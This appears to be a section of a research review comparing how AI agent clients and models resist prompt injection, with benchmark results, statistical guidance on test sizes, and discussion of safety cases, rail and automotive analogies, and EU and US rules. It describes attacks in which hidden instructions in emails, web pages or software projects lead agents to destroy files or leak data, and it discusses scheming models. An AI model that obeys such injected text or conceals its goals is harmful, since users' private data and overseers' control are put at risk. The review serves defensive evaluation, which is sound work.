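Several newer experiments test agents with real tools in a sandbox. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran four models in three agents, OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. Each of their 128 cases combines an ordinary task with a hostile instruction in something the agent reads, such as a settings guide or an email. They ran every case three times from a clean start. The table gives the attack success rates.

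| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

A company that tested only in OpenClaw would have rated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about equally safe. In Hermes, however, attacks on DeepSeek succeeded nearly three times as often. GLM-5.2 completed at least 92% of the ordinary tasks in every agent, so failure to do the work does not explain why it was safer in Nanobot.

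Which agent is safest also depends on the type of harm. GLM-5.2 had its lowest attack success rate in Nanobot, but attacks left a lasting change there in 18.8% of runs, compared with 4.0% in Hermes. Recognising an attack often didn't stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded. Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge the outcomes from the logs and recorded changes. This is less reliable than directly checking whether the harm occurred, but probably not unreliable enough to explain gaps this large.

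Bagmar and Saraf's experiment comes close to the ideal design. They gave the same model the same project in two coding tools, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, with setup instructions that pointed to an untrusted source of software. Neither tool was safer in general. Opus 4.8 caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with an outside web address as the source, caught it in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI.

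They attribute the first result to a pause in Claude Code before commands run, and the second to security instructions in Copilot CLI's system prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either because it swapped whole tools. A tester could check the second explanation by giving Claude Code similar instructions.

Other experiments compare a product with a simpler setup, and the effect goes in both directions. *CARI* (2026) developed attacks in a minimal coding scaffold and then reused them in finished products. The success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini moved to Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to Claude Code. Testing only in the minimal scaffold would therefore have overstated the risk from these particular attacks in the products. But some attacks still worked every time in both products while others stopped working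 completely, and the researchers couldn't tell at that stage whether the products resisted the harmful action or only the wording. An attacker who developed the attacks in Codex might well do better.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found large increases instead. The researchers sent harmful requests to four models directly and through five agents built for scientific work. In one test, an automated attacker revised each request based on the model's replies. The attacker succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside an agent. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. With plain requests, though, one of the five agents had about the same rate as the bare models or a slightly lower one, so testing only that agent in that way would have missed the increases.

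### Evidence that the model matters more

In *Trojan Horse*, by contrast, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that attack success depended more on the model than on the agent. They built 384 software projects with hidden malicious code, each of which had already succeeded against at least one coding agent, and replayed them with different combinations of model and agent. Changing the model within an agent moved the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the agent for a given model moved it by at most 9.1. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate between 27.6% and 29.4% in all four agents and was always the safest of the models compared. Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a safe model first and an agent second.

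This is good evidence for their type of attack, but it doesn't carry over to every other type. GLM-5.2's results varied by less than 3 points across Yang and colleagues' four agents and by 42 points across Bai and colleagues' three, although OpenClaw was in both experiments. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. The malicious code in Yang and colleagues' experiment runs as part of normal development work, so the outcome depends largely on whether the model notices it. Many of the attacks in Bai and colleagues' experiment involve settings, add-ons and stored memories, which each agent handles differently. Testing both sets of attacks in the same agents would settle the question, but nobody has published such a test.

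In Bai and colleagues' results, the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of agent. The best and worst models were 43 to 51 points apart within a single agent, while a single model varied by 16 to 42 points between agents. Someone choosing both would do well to start with the model, but even the smallest gap between agents, 16 points, is too large to ignore.

The results also conflict on which models' safety depends most on the software around them. Feng and colleagues ran 86,496 trials with 11 models in five coding agents and found that the choice of agent matters more for stronger models, because weaker ones are vulnerable in all of them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the safest model varied less between agents than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was much easier to attack. It would therefore be unwise to skip testing either strong or weak models in a new client.

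Feng and colleagues designed their tasks so that agents could make decisions without frequently asking for approval. Their results therefore describe agents that work mostly unattended, and a client with an effective approval step could do better. Because people often approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, a vendor should measure that improvement before claiming it.

### Browsers

Published tests of browser agents are further from the ideal design. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) put misleading safety warnings on a web page and asked four browser products for a recommendation, 20 times each. Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the attacker's listing every time, Perplexity's Comet chose it 60% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex browser chose it 20%. These figures can help someone choose between the products as tested, but they don't show that Edge handles web pages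 worse than Codex, because the products may have used different models.

A browser agent also changes the page before the model reads it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) explains that some agents give the model a filtered version of the page's code, others an outline like those screen readers use, and others a screenshot. The conversion can remove or alter a hidden instruction. If one browser appears to resist an attack, its model may never have received the instruction, and a later change to the conversion could expose the weakness. Testers should therefore save both a copy of the page and the input the model received.

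*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) comes closest to a fixed-model test. It gives each model the same summarising task on the same 100 pages containing real injected instructions, and varies only the form in which the model receives the page. It doesn't compare complete browser agents because they differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The test ends with the summary, so it can't show what a browser would do with a harmful request. A developer who controls a browser product could run the test first with the page reader alone and then with the whole product.

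### How many cases a comparison needs

A moderate difference measured between clients may be due to chance. A benchmark of 120 prompt-injection cases, published in April 2026, found attack success rates of 40.0%, 48.6% and 45.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks. If each framework had 120 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.6-point gap between the first two is about −4 to +21 points, so the second framework could be much more vulnerable than the first or slightly less.

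The standard error of the gap is √(0.400 × 0.600/120 + 0.486 × 0.514/120), or about 6.4 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A tester would need about 520 cases per framework to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

The percentages fit 144, 175 and 165 successes in 360 runs each, and the benchmark's total of 2,520 runs fits three runs of every case. If all 360 runs were independent, the interval would shrink to about +1 to +16 points and the gap would look real. But runs of the same case are related, because an agent that falls for an email once will probably fall for it again. Extra runs improve the estimate for those 120 cases but help less in estimating results for cases outside the set. Gringras handled the same issue by treating all the answers to one question as a group when he calculated his intervals.

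That benchmark also counted a planted secret as stolen if it appeared in an email draft, so a framework got no credit for a sandbox that would have blocked the email. The comparison therefore probably shows more about how the frameworks affect the model's behaviour than about their protections.

Using the same cases in both clients makes a comparison more precise, as long as the tester compares the results case by case. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks in two clients, and 12 fail only in the first and 2 only in the second. The tasks that fail in both or neither don't show which client is safer. If the clients were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. If two frameworks gave different results on a fifth of the cases, detecting a gap of 8.6 points with this method would take about 210 cases instead of 520.

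Large differences can be detected with even fewer cases. Bagmar and Saraf's results of 10 of 10 and 9 of 30 have 95% intervals of about 72% to 100% and 17% to 48%, which don't overlap. In Bai and colleagues' test, GLM-5.2's 42-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot has an interval of about 32 to 52 points, even if the three runs of each case are counted as one. But a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

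### What a test without failures can prove

A client that passes every test can still have a failure rate too low for the test to reveal. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. This is called the rule of three. For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. The same rule gave the 2.3% limit for the browser agent, which had no failures in 129 scenarios.

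A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable for a harmless mistake but not for a leak of medical records. If the tested situation arises 50,000 times a year in a product, the product could fail 500 times at that rate. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Running 300 cases ten times each wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same case aren't independent.

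The rule works reasonably well for accidents, such as an assistant mixing up two customers, if the test cases are a random sample of real use. It fails against attackers who adapt, because they search for an attempt that works instead of picking at random from the tester's list.

Yang and colleagues' results show that an upper limit calculated from failed attacks can be far too low when the attacker adapts. They tested attacks meant to destroy files on one model in one coding agent, across 34 projects. When the attacker had a single attempt per project and no information about the agent, every attack failed, so the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 9% on the success rate. When the attacker could choose better hiding places and learn from each failure, it succeeded against the same model and agent on 15 of the 34 projects, or 44%. For data theft, the same change raised the number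 of projects successfully attacked from 1 to 26. A thousand more trials of the first kind would have produced a much lower limit and made the conclusion more misleading.

In the browser test, Comet resisted ordinary injected instructions in all 20 attempts, which would suggest that it follows them less than about 15% of the time. But it followed the misleading safety warnings in 12 of 20 attempts.

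Testers should report an attack success rate together with the number of attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could see the results and adapt to them. Yang and colleagues' attacker needed about eight test runs per project to destroy files, which anyone with a copy of the product could easily do. Testers should also let the attacker adapt to each client separately, because an attack perfected against one client will often do worse in another, making the second client look safer than it is.

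A company with a limited budget could first run the same fixed set of tasks in all its clients, since this is cheap and easy to repeat after an update. It could then spend the rest of the budget testing the client with the most access to private data against an adaptive attacker, even if that client did best on the fixed tasks.

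## Choosing between a safety case for the model and one for each product

A company that offers three models in eight products has 24 combinations, and few companies have the resources to test them all against an attacker who adapts. Much of that testing would be unnecessary if evidence about a model applied to every product that used it, but researchers disagree about how much of the evidence does.

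### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking only at the model. In their first example, phishing, the email often looks like an ordinary one about a deadline, and the harmful part is the web page it links to, which is not part of the model's input. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

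They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented. They still think developers should block all nude images, and they accept that a developer can try to enforce this in the model. That concession weakens the claim in the essay's title, because it means the model can be a sensible place to prevent a harm that depends on context.

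The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe takes a similar view in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. For someone writing a safety case, deciding where to put each measure is more practical than deciding what safety is a property of.

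*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) takes a safety-engineering approach to the same dispute. It uses "upstream" safety for what a general-purpose model can do wherever people use it, such as helping someone make a bomb, and "downstream" safety for a whole system in a particular setting. For example, the same humanoid robot might work in a care home or a factory. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. McDermid and colleagues consider downstream analysis essential and want developers' upstream tests to inform it.

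### Which risks travel with the model

A model's dangerous knowledge is almost entirely the same in every product that runs it, so a test of that knowledge holds for all of them. Anthropic points out that refusal training and filters guard against dangerous outputs but don't change what the model knows. A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, as the research group EleutherAI did. Its paper *Deep Ignorance* argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about.

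Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such information is often on the internet anyway, and that a bioterrorist's hardest steps are getting materials and working in a laboratory. That is a good reason to doubt how much the model's knowledge adds to the danger, but the knowledge is still in the model. The client also matters because its filters may block an answer, and its web search may give the model information that the developer deliberately left out of the training data. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining measures in the training data, the model and the surrounding system, because each fails in different ways.

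Deceptive tendencies come mostly from training, so every client that uses the model gets them to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse and hardly discusses these tendencies, so O'Keefe's position is stronger here. But instructions can change how often the model deceives, as the text added in Codex changed how often it left obstacles unreported, and the client's access determines how much damage deception can do.

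In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One step in the argument is that severe harm would require the stealth of a top human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes this step by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were mistakes, made without any stealth, in systems where one change could do enormous damage. Because the possible harm depends on what a model has access to, a slightly deceptive model may be a serious danger in a tool that releases software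 even if it is only a nuisance in a chat window.

Data leaks depend most on the client, which supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to prompt injection than to misuse. For data leaks it seems to apply more strongly, because a model can follow a hidden instruction and still leak nothing if the client gives it no private data.

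| Risk | What travels with the model | What the client determines |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | What the model knows and its trained refusals | Filters, web search and who has access |
| Deceptive tendencies | The tendency and the skill to hide it | Instructions, monitoring and what the model can change |
| Data leaks | How readily the model follows injected instructions | Private data, sources of hostile text and ways out |

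All three rows have something in both columns, so a case that covers only the model or only the client leaves a gap.

### One case for each model

DeepMind's case is the best public example of a safety case for a model. Its external reviewers praised its clear structure but had trouble working out what it covered. The case doesn't specify whether "the model" includes scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. It is for "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. It also doesn't define severe harm or state how long the argument remains valid. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. These gaps may matter less if it was research.

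A customer would have further difficulties. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to apply DeepMind's argument to RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work beside people. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the engineers and managers who had to decide whether a Gemini coding agent could write the robots' software.

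The argument didn't transfer to RobotCorp. It relied on DeepMind's oversight of its own staff and systems, and as Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The harm thresholds also differed, since the external reviewers had taken severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion and RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Finally, RobotCorp couldn't rule out that its own scaffold, tools and memory would give the agent a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

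The team eventually wrote its own argument, based on checks on the agent's code and ways to shut down affected robots. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls first. This was a role-play with little real evidence, but it realistically shows what a customer can do with a safety case written for someone else's building.

### A full case for each product

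The opposite approach is to write a complete safety case for each combination of model and product. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a case cover the whole "macrosystem", meaning all the AI systems and supporting infrastructure that a developer wants to deploy. The developer then has to justify its claims about the setting, such as the claim that outsiders can't steal the model.

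This approach is the most likely to catch a problem that involves both the model and the client, but it is also the most expensive. A broad scope can reduce the number of cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect many cases to cover widespread deployment with open-ended use. But a case must state the scope in which it is valid, and if that scope includes a web chat, a phone app and a coding agent, the case needs evidence for all three.

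### Linked cases

The third approach is to divide the argument. Each model has a case that states what the developer has shown and what the developer assumes about the client. Each product has a case about its own features, users and data. A short compatibility check for each combination then shows that the product meets the assumptions in the model's case. McDermid and colleagues sketch a similar structure, in which an argument about the general model supports one about the system that uses it.

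With three models and eight products, writing a full case for every combination would take 24 cases. Linked cases would take 11, three for the models and eight for the products, plus 24 short checks. The external review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, with six people each working roughly one day a week for three months. Suppose writing any case takes as long as that review, which is probably optimistic, and each check takes a week, or a quarter of a person-month.

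| | Full cases | Linked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial work | 24 × 4 = 96 person-months | 11 × 4 + 24 × 0.25 = 50 person-months |
| A fourth model | 8 × 4 = 32 | 4 + 8 × 0.25 = 6 |
| A ninth product | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 + 3 × 0.25 = 4.75 |

Linked cases still take less work initially if a check takes less than about 2.2 person-months, which is (96 − 44)/24. The largest proportional reduction in work, about 81%, comes when a new model arrives, which happens several times a year.

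The comparison slightly overstates the hours saved by linked cases, because nobody would write 24 full cases from scratch. People would copy most of the text from one case to the next. But copying can also carry an assumption about one product into the case for another without anyone noticing. A company with one model and one product has no reason to split its safety case, since a single case for the product would cover both.

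Some products use one model to check another's work, which increases the number of combinations. If each of the eight products can use any of the three models for the main task and any of them as the checker, there are 72 combinations. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations, so the checker may miss the mistakes the main model makes. An assessment that treats the two models as independent would overstate the protection.

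### Interactions that a short check can miss

The main objection to linked cases is that a model and a client can each look safe alone and still fail together. In the earlier experiment with coding tools, one Claude model was safer in Claude Code and another was safer in Copilot CLI. Nobody could have predicted this from separate rankings of the models and the tools.

A compatibility check that only involves reading two documents would miss such a problem, so the check could include a short test of the actual combination. In that experiment, ten runs in each tool were enough to show the difference for one of the models. A short test would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, but a full safety case would find more of these problems only if someone used the extra time to test for them.

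A company can also reduce the number of interactions between model and client that matter. If a client removes every outside image regardless of what the model writes, the risk from those images doesn't depend on the model. With a fixed limit like this, the company can change models without repeating that part of the safety case. It still needs to test each combination of model and client for limits that depend on the model's judgement, such as whether it warns the user.

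Another danger is that people test only what the model's case lists. *Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) describes this problem in railway signalling, where the document that engineers must deliver starts to determine which safety work they do, and they sometimes don't do work that nobody requests. A product team given a list of eight assumptions may well check only those eight, even if the most serious hazard comes from a feature the model's developer didn't know about. The product's case therefore needs its own search for hazards, done before anyone reads the list.

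The checks are also tempting to automate. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written safety documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them, which could easily happen with twenty-four nearly identical checks.

Linked cases seem best for a company with several models and products, with a full case for any combination of model and product whose failure would be very damaging. A coding agent that can release software to millions of computers probably needs a full case, while a bot that answers questions about opening hours doesn't.

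### How railway signalling does it

Railway engineers already divide safety cases this way. The European standard for electronic signalling systems, CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026*, covers generic products, generic applications and specific applications. A generic product might be a computer that controls signals and points. A generic application adapts it to a class of uses, such as one country's signalling rules. A specific application is the system at a particular station, with its own track layout.

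The 2024 draft of this edition includes clauses on dependencies between safety cases and on "safety-related application conditions", the rules a user must follow for the safety argument to hold. It also explains that the division saves work because once one country's authority has accepted a generic product, another can accept it without further assessment. This arrangement isn't meant for specific applications, because each station is different.

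According to the *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* from Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, a project may refer to generic cases to avoid repeating work, but only the case for the specific application can support an authorisation. The applicant must also detail constraints, dependencies and assumptions in every chapter. The same rule would suit AI products. A developer's safety case for its model could save its customers a lot of work, but it wouldn't by itself justify launching any product.

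Application conditions can also become a way to avoid repairs. Weits and Stanghellini describe a signalling system with a small error in how it calculated the distance of approaching trains. Correcting the generic application would have reopened its safety case, so the project team instead told signallers to release a route by hand only if they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train was standing still. This condition stayed in place for a long time. An AI developer could similarly tell customers never to let the model read untrusted text, but most customers of an email assistant couldn't comply.

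### How carmakers do it

Car suppliers often develop a part before they know which car will use it. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". According to training material from the chip manufacturer NXP, the supplier makes assumptions about the car, and the carmaker later confirms that they hold.

According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, the supplier of such a part documents the assumed use and environment, the safety requirements, the analyses of possible failures and the evidence that the part meets its requirements. The supplier also provides a safety manual that explains how to install, configure and test the part. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, likewise describes the manual as a statement of constraints and required activities.

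This can be hard even for a simple part. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor for cars. One manufacturer might install a motor at each wheel, another might install a single motor on the rear axle, and a third might put one at the back and one at each front wheel. A supplier that wants to cover every arrangement has a more complicated job than an engineer who analyses one car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer can't cover them all. It could properly cover a few common arrangements, such as a chat without tools, a chat with memory and a coding agent in a sandbox.

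Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply the equivalent of a safety manual. It would include the conditions of use, the known ways the model fails, and test results customers can use to estimate what a hostile or scheming model could do. The results would apply to an identified configuration, so customers could tell when the results were out of date. Barrett and colleagues say the leading developers don't currently provide this. System cards contain some of the same information, but they rarely tell a customer what its own client has to do for the results to hold.

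It is also unclear what a safety case for the model could establish. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can keep arguing that their most capable models are unable to cause harm, and they know of no safety case based on the claim that a model is harmless in any setting because its goals are good. For now, a realistic safety case for a model would contain measured failure rates and the conditions under which they apply.

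### Where the comparison fails

Signalling systems change slowly, partly because of the safety case. Weits and Stanghellini explain that any change after approval invalidates the case unless the engineers show that the change is insignificant or repeat the assessment. Since it is hard to tell which changes are significant, the cautious choice is to change nothing. AI companies release new models every few months and can change a hosted product on any day. If every change required a new approval, they would either stop improving their products or, more likely, ignore the safety case.

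Weits and Stanghellini propose that engineers continuously update the underlying safety records, so that a safety case is only a snapshot of them. This would suit AI products even better than trains, because a company can automatically rerun many of its tests whenever the model or client changes.

Attackers are a bigger difference, because they can look for the product where a failure would do the most harm, whereas faults in a signalling relay aren't targeted. EN 50129 leaves detailed cybersecurity requirements to other standards, and Weits and Stanghellini want to keep safety and security separate so that engineers can install security updates quickly. That separation makes sense for a signalling system, where much of the safety argument is about faults and mistakes. It doesn't work for a chat client that can leak data, because the argument that the client is safe is almost entirely about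 attackers. The rail industry is also moving towards considering safety and security together, and Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes a rail code of practice on "security-informed safety".

Engineers also know much more about how ordinary parts fail than about how models fail. EN 50129 has an annex on the failure modes of electronic components. For general-purpose models, McDermid and colleagues can offer only broad categories, such as a model that meets conditions unlike those in its training. They suggest making each category concrete for the product. For a self-driving vehicle that moves from France to Germany, an engineer would ask whether any road signs differ in meaning or size. For a chat client, the engineer might ask whether the model still recognises a hidden instruction in a scanned letter or in another language.

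Finally, model developers are often trying to change the property that the safety argument relies on. DeepMind's case depends partly on the model's limited awareness of its situation. The external reviewers point out that some of this awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer has reason to increase it. A car supplier would rarely work to remove the property that makes its part safe. A model case that relies on a lack of ability therefore needs an expiry date and a specified test result that would end it sooner.

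### A small linked case

Suppose advisers at a housing charity use a chat client to summarise letters from landlords. The client remembers details of tenants' cases between conversations and can display images. It has no web search, connected accounts or code tool. The charity wants to know whether hidden instructions in a letter could make the client send tenants' data to a stranger. This example and its numbers are invented.

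| Part of the case | Claim or assumption | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product's main claim | For three months, no letter makes the client send out tenants' data without a click | The rows below | Links that an adviser clicks need a separate argument |
| Model's case | The named version writes a harmful image address in at most 5% of attacks | Tests with an adaptive attacker, with stored memories in the input | A more skilful attacker |
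| Assumption about images | Every app loads images only from the charity's own storage | A rule on the server, and a test image in each app, log and preview | An app released later, or a stranger who gains access to the storage |
| Assumption about memory | Only text that an adviser types can create a memory | A review of the software, and tests over several sessions | Advisers may paste a letter into the message box |
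| Assumption about tools | Nothing else in the client can contact an outside server | The model's tool list and the network log | The vendor may switch on a new tool by default |
| Assumption about the version | The client uses the model, instructions and filters that the developer tested | The version name in each response, and the vendor's settings | The developer may change a filter without notice |
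| Compatibility check | The model and client behave together as both cases assume | 100 attacks in the finished client | Failures too rare for 100 attacks to reveal |

The images and the memory need checking together. Suppose advisers upload 20,000 letters in three months and 20 contain hostile text. If the model writes a harmful address in 5% of those 20 cases, it writes one per quarter. If the phone app, which handles 15% of conversations, lacks the rule about images, the expected number of leaks is 0.15 per quarter, or about one every 20 months.

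The risk is higher if letters can also create memories. Suppose that 2 of the 20 hostile letters plant an instruction in memory, and each instruction affects 30 later conversations. Those 60 conversations raise the number of occasions for a harmful address from 20 to 80. At the same 5% rate, the model writes four harmful addresses, and the phone app leaks data 0.6 times per quarter, or more than twice a year.

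An assessor who looked at each feature separately could easily miss this. A false memory alone might seem to cause only a wrong answer, and the calculation for images alone would count each letter once. Together, the two features make the risk four times as large as that calculation suggests. Critics of linked cases have this kind of interaction in mind, and the charity can find it only by testing every app over several conversations.

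The result in this example depends most on the assumption that the rule about images holds in every app. If it does, the expected number of leaks through images is zero whether the model writes one harmful address or four. The 5% figure then matters mainly for wrong answers, and the charity could switch to a somewhat weaker model without making this leak more likely. If the rule fails in one app, preventing the leak there depends almost entirely on the model. The charity would therefore do better to check the rule than to work out whether the true figure is 5% or 4%.

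### Changes that reopen the case

The charity's safety case is valid only for the product it describes. The people responsible for a safety case should agree in advance which changes require them to review it again, because after a change is made, everyone involved has a reason to call that change minor.

| Change | Effect on the model's case | What to reopen in the product's case |
|---|---|---|
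| A new model or version | It needs a new case | The compatibility check and every claim that relies on the model's behaviour |
| A new tool | None, if the developer tested a similar tool | Ways for data to leave and what the model can change |
| A new connected account | Usually none | What a leak could expose and who can send text to the model |
| A new default setting | None, unless it changes the instructions or the amount of reasoning | The assumption that the setting affects, for users who never open the settings page |
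| A new platform, such as a phone app | Usually none | Every rule that the new app has to apply itself |
| A new way of creating or using memories | New tests, if the model now receives different stored text | Tests over several sessions, and the combined risk with images |
| New instructions or filters | Its failure rates may no longer apply | The compatibility check |
| New users or more sensitive data | Usually none | How much harm is acceptable |
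| A published attack on a similar product | New tests, if the attack depends on the model | The feature that the attack used |

Most of these changes don't affect the model's safety case, which is another reason to divide the work. For example, OpenAI released a Mac app without the check on image addresses. A product safety case with the platform row above would have required testing that app before release.

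The case also needs an end date, because some changes go unnoticed. RobotCorp's hypothetical case lasted three months. If the company moved to a new version of Gemini within that period, the updated agent lost permission to add code to the product until someone repeated the validation. A chat client could similarly run a new model without memory or external images until the compatibility check is complete, which would leave users with fewer features for a week or two.

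The company also has to react when the risk grows between assessments. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a reaction time of one month, which it calls arbitrary, for a developer to notice a rising risk and change the deployment before the risk passes an acceptable level. A month may be reasonable for a slow increase in misuse, but it is much too long for a data leak that a stranger can repeat every day. A client that handles private data therefore needs a way to switch off a feature within hours.

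A company can often preserve its safety case by staying on the model version it tested, but newer models generally resist prompt injection better, so staying isn't always the cautious choice. A charity that waited three months for a complete reassessment might spend that time using the more vulnerable model. It could shorten the wait by running the adaptive tests on the new version first, since those bear most directly on the reason for switching.

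The team can immediately release changes that only remove a capability, such as turning off image loading after an attack is published, and update the safety case afterwards. Turning the feature back on would count as a new default setting.

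## Who must supply the evidence under current law and standards

The housing charity in the last example could check only part of its safety case itself, because it neither trained the model nor wrote the client. For many products, one company trains the model (the developer), another builds the client (the builder), and a third runs the client with its own data and staff (the operator). Each can test some things and has to ask the others about the rest.

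| Company | What it can test | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's knowledge, refusals and resistance to injected instructions, in setups it chooses | The instructions, tools and memory that builders add, and reports of failures |
| Builder | What each app displays, fetches, stores and runs, and how the finished client behaves under attack | The exact model version, the active filters, failure rates with their test conditions, and the kind of data the operator will add |
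| Operator | Its own permissions and settings, and whether its staff read approval prompts | A list of apps, tools and outgoing requests, notice of changes, and the vendors' rules for handling vulnerability reports |

Although the operator has the most to lose, it has the least access. The charity could send a test image through every app, but it couldn't detect that the developer had changed a filter, and it may have no contract with the developer. A large customer can negotiate the right to test the product and get advance notice of new features. A small one usually has to accept standard terms, so it depends more on what the law requires the other two companies to disclose.

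### The EU's split between models and systems

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In the three-company case, the developer has duties for the model, the builder for the system, and the operator (the "deployer") for how it uses the system.

The duties for models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Developers must give builders enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits. The information the Act requires includes the model's intended tasks, its input formats and what a builder needs to integrate it, but not safety test results, so a builder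 who wants attack success rates has to ask for them.

Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers can follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to BCLP, signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model.

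The safety chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories agree to consider the system around the model, other software that may include it, and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Their tests should also match the expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. A developer that expects people to run its model in coding agents therefore can't rely on tests of the bare model alone. BCLP also lists tools for companies that deploy the model as a possible safety measure.

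However, the Code mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A client application that leaks tenants' letters would rarely count as a systemic risk, even if the leak seriously harmed the tenants.

The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. A tool that summarises landlords' letters probably isn't high-risk, but it might be if it helped a public authority decide who qualifies for housing benefit. The builder of a high-risk system must show that it is accurate, robust and secure, including against inputs designed to make the model fail. The operator must follow the builder's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. The Act also requires the builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information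 and technical access the builder needs, an arrangement close to the exchange of evidence in linked safety cases.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026), partly to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. An operator that buys a high-risk client in December 2026 can ask for this evidence, but the Act doesn't yet oblige the builder to produce it.

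The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, currently matters more for leaks of personal data, and it applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. The operator usually decides why and how the client processes people's data, so it must choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees and assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. This places much of the burden of proof on the operator, the company that knows least about the client. Builders often process data on the operator's behalf, so they have duties too. But an operator that never asks about memory or automatic fetching can hardly show that it chose carefully.

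### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A builder that only connects to such a model has no duties under the law. A California Assembly analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

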